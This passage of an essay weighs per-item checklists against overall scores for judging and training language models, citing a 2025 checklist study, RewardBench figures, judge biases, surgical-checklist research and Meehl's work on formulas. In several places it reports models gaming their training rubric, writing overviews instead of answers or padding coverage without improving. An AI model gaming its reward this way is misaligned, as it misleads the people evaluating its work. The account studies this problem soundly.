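*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) applies the same idea to training, with a separate checklist for each of 130,000 user requests. For each request, a language model produced answers of varying quality. A larger model then wrote the checklist by listing the ways those answers could fail, and weighted each item by importance. The larger model also scored pairs of answers from 0 to 100 on every item, and a program checked items that code could verify, such as the number of commas. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, was then trained to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher weighted average.

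The table compares this method with other ways of training the same model. The first two benchmarks measure how well a model follows detailed instructions. In the last two, a judge model compares the trained model's answers with those of a GPT-4 model.

| Training signal | IFEval | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 75.0 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Imitating a larger model | 66.9 | 73.5 | 32.6 | 36.1 |
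| Skywork reward model | 75.8 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 73.8 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Average over four fixed qualities | 71.5 | 80.0 | 52.8 | 33.7 |
| One overall score from a judge | 73.0 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Checklist | 77.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Checklist training also raised the share of answers that met every constraint on a fifth benchmark, FollowBench, from 71.4 to 75.3 per cent. It was the only method that improved the model on all five benchmarks, although training with the Skywork reward model produced better results on the two general benchmarks.

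The comparison with the overall score is the most useful because both used the same large model as the judge. Asking the model for one number lowered the FollowBench result to 70.3 per cent. Asking it about each checklist item, without help from any program, raised the result to 73.8 per cent, so most of the gain over the overall score came from the checklist.

The row for four fixed qualities is less encouraging for safety evaluators. Averaging scores for instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty gave mixed results, and these qualities are much closer to the broad ones on official lists than a specific question about commas is. The study therefore supports breaking a request into specific questions much more strongly than it supports scoring every answer on the same few qualities.

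The results also depended on the starting model. For a version that had not already been trained to follow instructions, checklist training raised the FollowBench result from 38.8 to 51.7 per cent, but training it to imitate ordinary conversations raised the result more, to 55.8 per cent.

Checklist training also produced a mild form of the failure seen with summed medical rubrics. In early experiments, the model sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. To address this, the researchers added one item, with the maximum weight, to every checklist. It covered whether the response addressed the request directly, without excess material, and suited the context, which is close to an overall judgement.

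### How well checklists and overall judges match people

The same study measured how often checklist scores picked the answer that RewardBench, a public test of reward models, labels as better. Guessing would be right half the time. Skywork and ArmoRM, both trained to predict preferences, give each answer a single overall reward:

| | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 80.7% | 71.4% | 88.5% |
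| ArmoRM | 76.8% | 90.5% | 97.3% |
| Skywork | 89.9% | 93.0% | 98.1% |

The checklists did worst on safety, probably in part because their items came from the user's request. A request for help with a crime yields a checklist of things that would help someone commit it. The study states that its method is no substitute for safety training. Skywork matched the preference labels better but made the model worse on FollowBench, which shows that agreement with those labels is a poor guide to training value.

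Judges that give a single overall score also make mistakes. The overall judge gave 100 to both a correct Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?" and a garbled string containing fragments of several languages. With the checklist, the same judge scored the correct translation 95.2 and the garbled one 0. Judge models also tend to favour the first answer presented and text that resembles their own.

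The best-known bias is a preference for longer answers. AlpacaEval publishes a second score that corrects for length. On that score, Skywork's lead over the untrained model shrinks from 11.3 points to 5.3, and the checklist model's lead shrinks from 2.7 points to 0.9. But in the medical experiments, judges without a rubric usually chose the shorter answers from before training, while the summed rubric rewarded the longer ones. Splitting a judgement into criteria doesn't by itself remove a bias towards length, because a longer answer has more chances to satisfy each criterion.

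### Surgical checklists

The most famous evidence for checklists comes from operating theatres. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) introduced a 19-item list at eight hospitals, in places from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The surgical team had to stop and go through items aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient left the room. Some items were simple checks, such as whether the patient had received antibiotics, while others prompted discussion, such as what the surgeon and the anaesthetist thought might go wrong.

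The researchers compared 3,733 patients before the change with 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent. The study had no control group, and staff may have worked more carefully because they knew about it.

Ontario provided a much larger test when its health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 200,000 procedures at 101 hospitals, in three-month periods before and after each hospital adopted one. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant. The result is compatible with a fall of up to about 20 per cent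 in the odds of death, but not with anything like the near-halving in the first study.

The two programmes differed in how staff used the list. The first eight hospitals each had a local leader, management support and staff training, and they had to introduce team briefings. Ontario required no formal team training, yet its hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 per cent of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, disputed such figures in an editorial that accompanied the Ontario study (covered in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*).

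A later study supports that doubt. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, watched video of 45 operations in one Copenhagen operating theatre. Medical records showed staff completing 89 per cent of the checklist items, but the video showed them completing 47 per cent. The researchers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, so staff may have done some of the missing checks silently. However, the checklist relies on staff saying items aloud so that colleagues share what they know.

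Results from one of the original eight hospitals also suggest that the talking matters. Staff there carried out all six of the safety steps that the researchers tracked on 94 per cent of patients, both before and after the checklist was introduced. The complication rate still fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. Better performance of those six steps can't explain the fall, but briefings, the other checklist items or staff knowing they were being studied could.

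Ontario's experience fits the AI practitioners' worry that colleagues would tick boxes without thinking. It also suggests that checklists can get people to talk to each other, a use that separate scoring tends to neglect. A surgeon may expect heavy bleeding while the anaesthetist knows that the patient has a weak heart. An item that makes them talk can reveal this dangerous combination, which ticked boxes alone can't.

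### Training targets and rare cases

The case for separate scores is strongest when scoring doesn't change what it measures. The Oregon students earned their grades before Dawes wrote his formula, and they never saw it. But a model trained to raise a score can learn to cover more topics without improving its answers.

The timing of scoring may help explain why checklist training went better than training on summed medical rubrics. The checklist study scored pairs of answers that the model had written before training began. The medical experiments scored new answers at every training step, which gave the model many more chances to find and exploit weaknesses in the rubric. The tasks and tests also differed, so testing this explanation would require an experiment that uses one set of checklists with both methods.

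A method can also be very accurate on average and still miss every serious failure. Suppose that 5 of the benefits adviser's 10,000 conversations contain the harmful combination. A formula that approves all 10,000 makes 5 errors. A human reviewer who catches all 5 but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest makes about 100 errors. The formula is more accurate, but the reviewer is the better choice if missing a harmful conversation is more than 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

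Critics raised a similar objection to Dawes, that correlations don't measure how serious different mistakes are. He replied that most social decisions involve choosing the best of several options, for which a good ranking is enough. That is a fair answer for university admissions, but not for deciding whether a system is safe enough to release, since even the best candidate may be unacceptable.

Grove and Meehl's figures on interactions have the same limitation. Excluding one unusually large study, formulas that let one factor change the effect of another gained only about two percentage points over those that didn't. This is good evidence that interactions seldom matter much to average accuracy in these fields, but it gives no reason to think the rare exceptions are harmless.

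Meehl gave his own example of when to ignore a formula. The formula gives a professor an 84 per cent chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but he has just broken his leg and is in a hip cast. Grove and Meehl warn against stretching the example, because experts find such exceptions too often. If experts were usually right when they overruled a formula, they would be more accurate than the formula overall, and the studies show that they aren't.

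They admitted, however, that a few well-founded exceptions could be lost among many careless disagreements, and they knew of no study that had separated the two. They advised overruling a formula only when the fact and its consequence are both nearly certain. A tester who points out that the benefits adviser never asks about health, and that ill claimants will therefore miss the exemption, comes close to that standard. The testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off were right, even though their impression did not come close to it.
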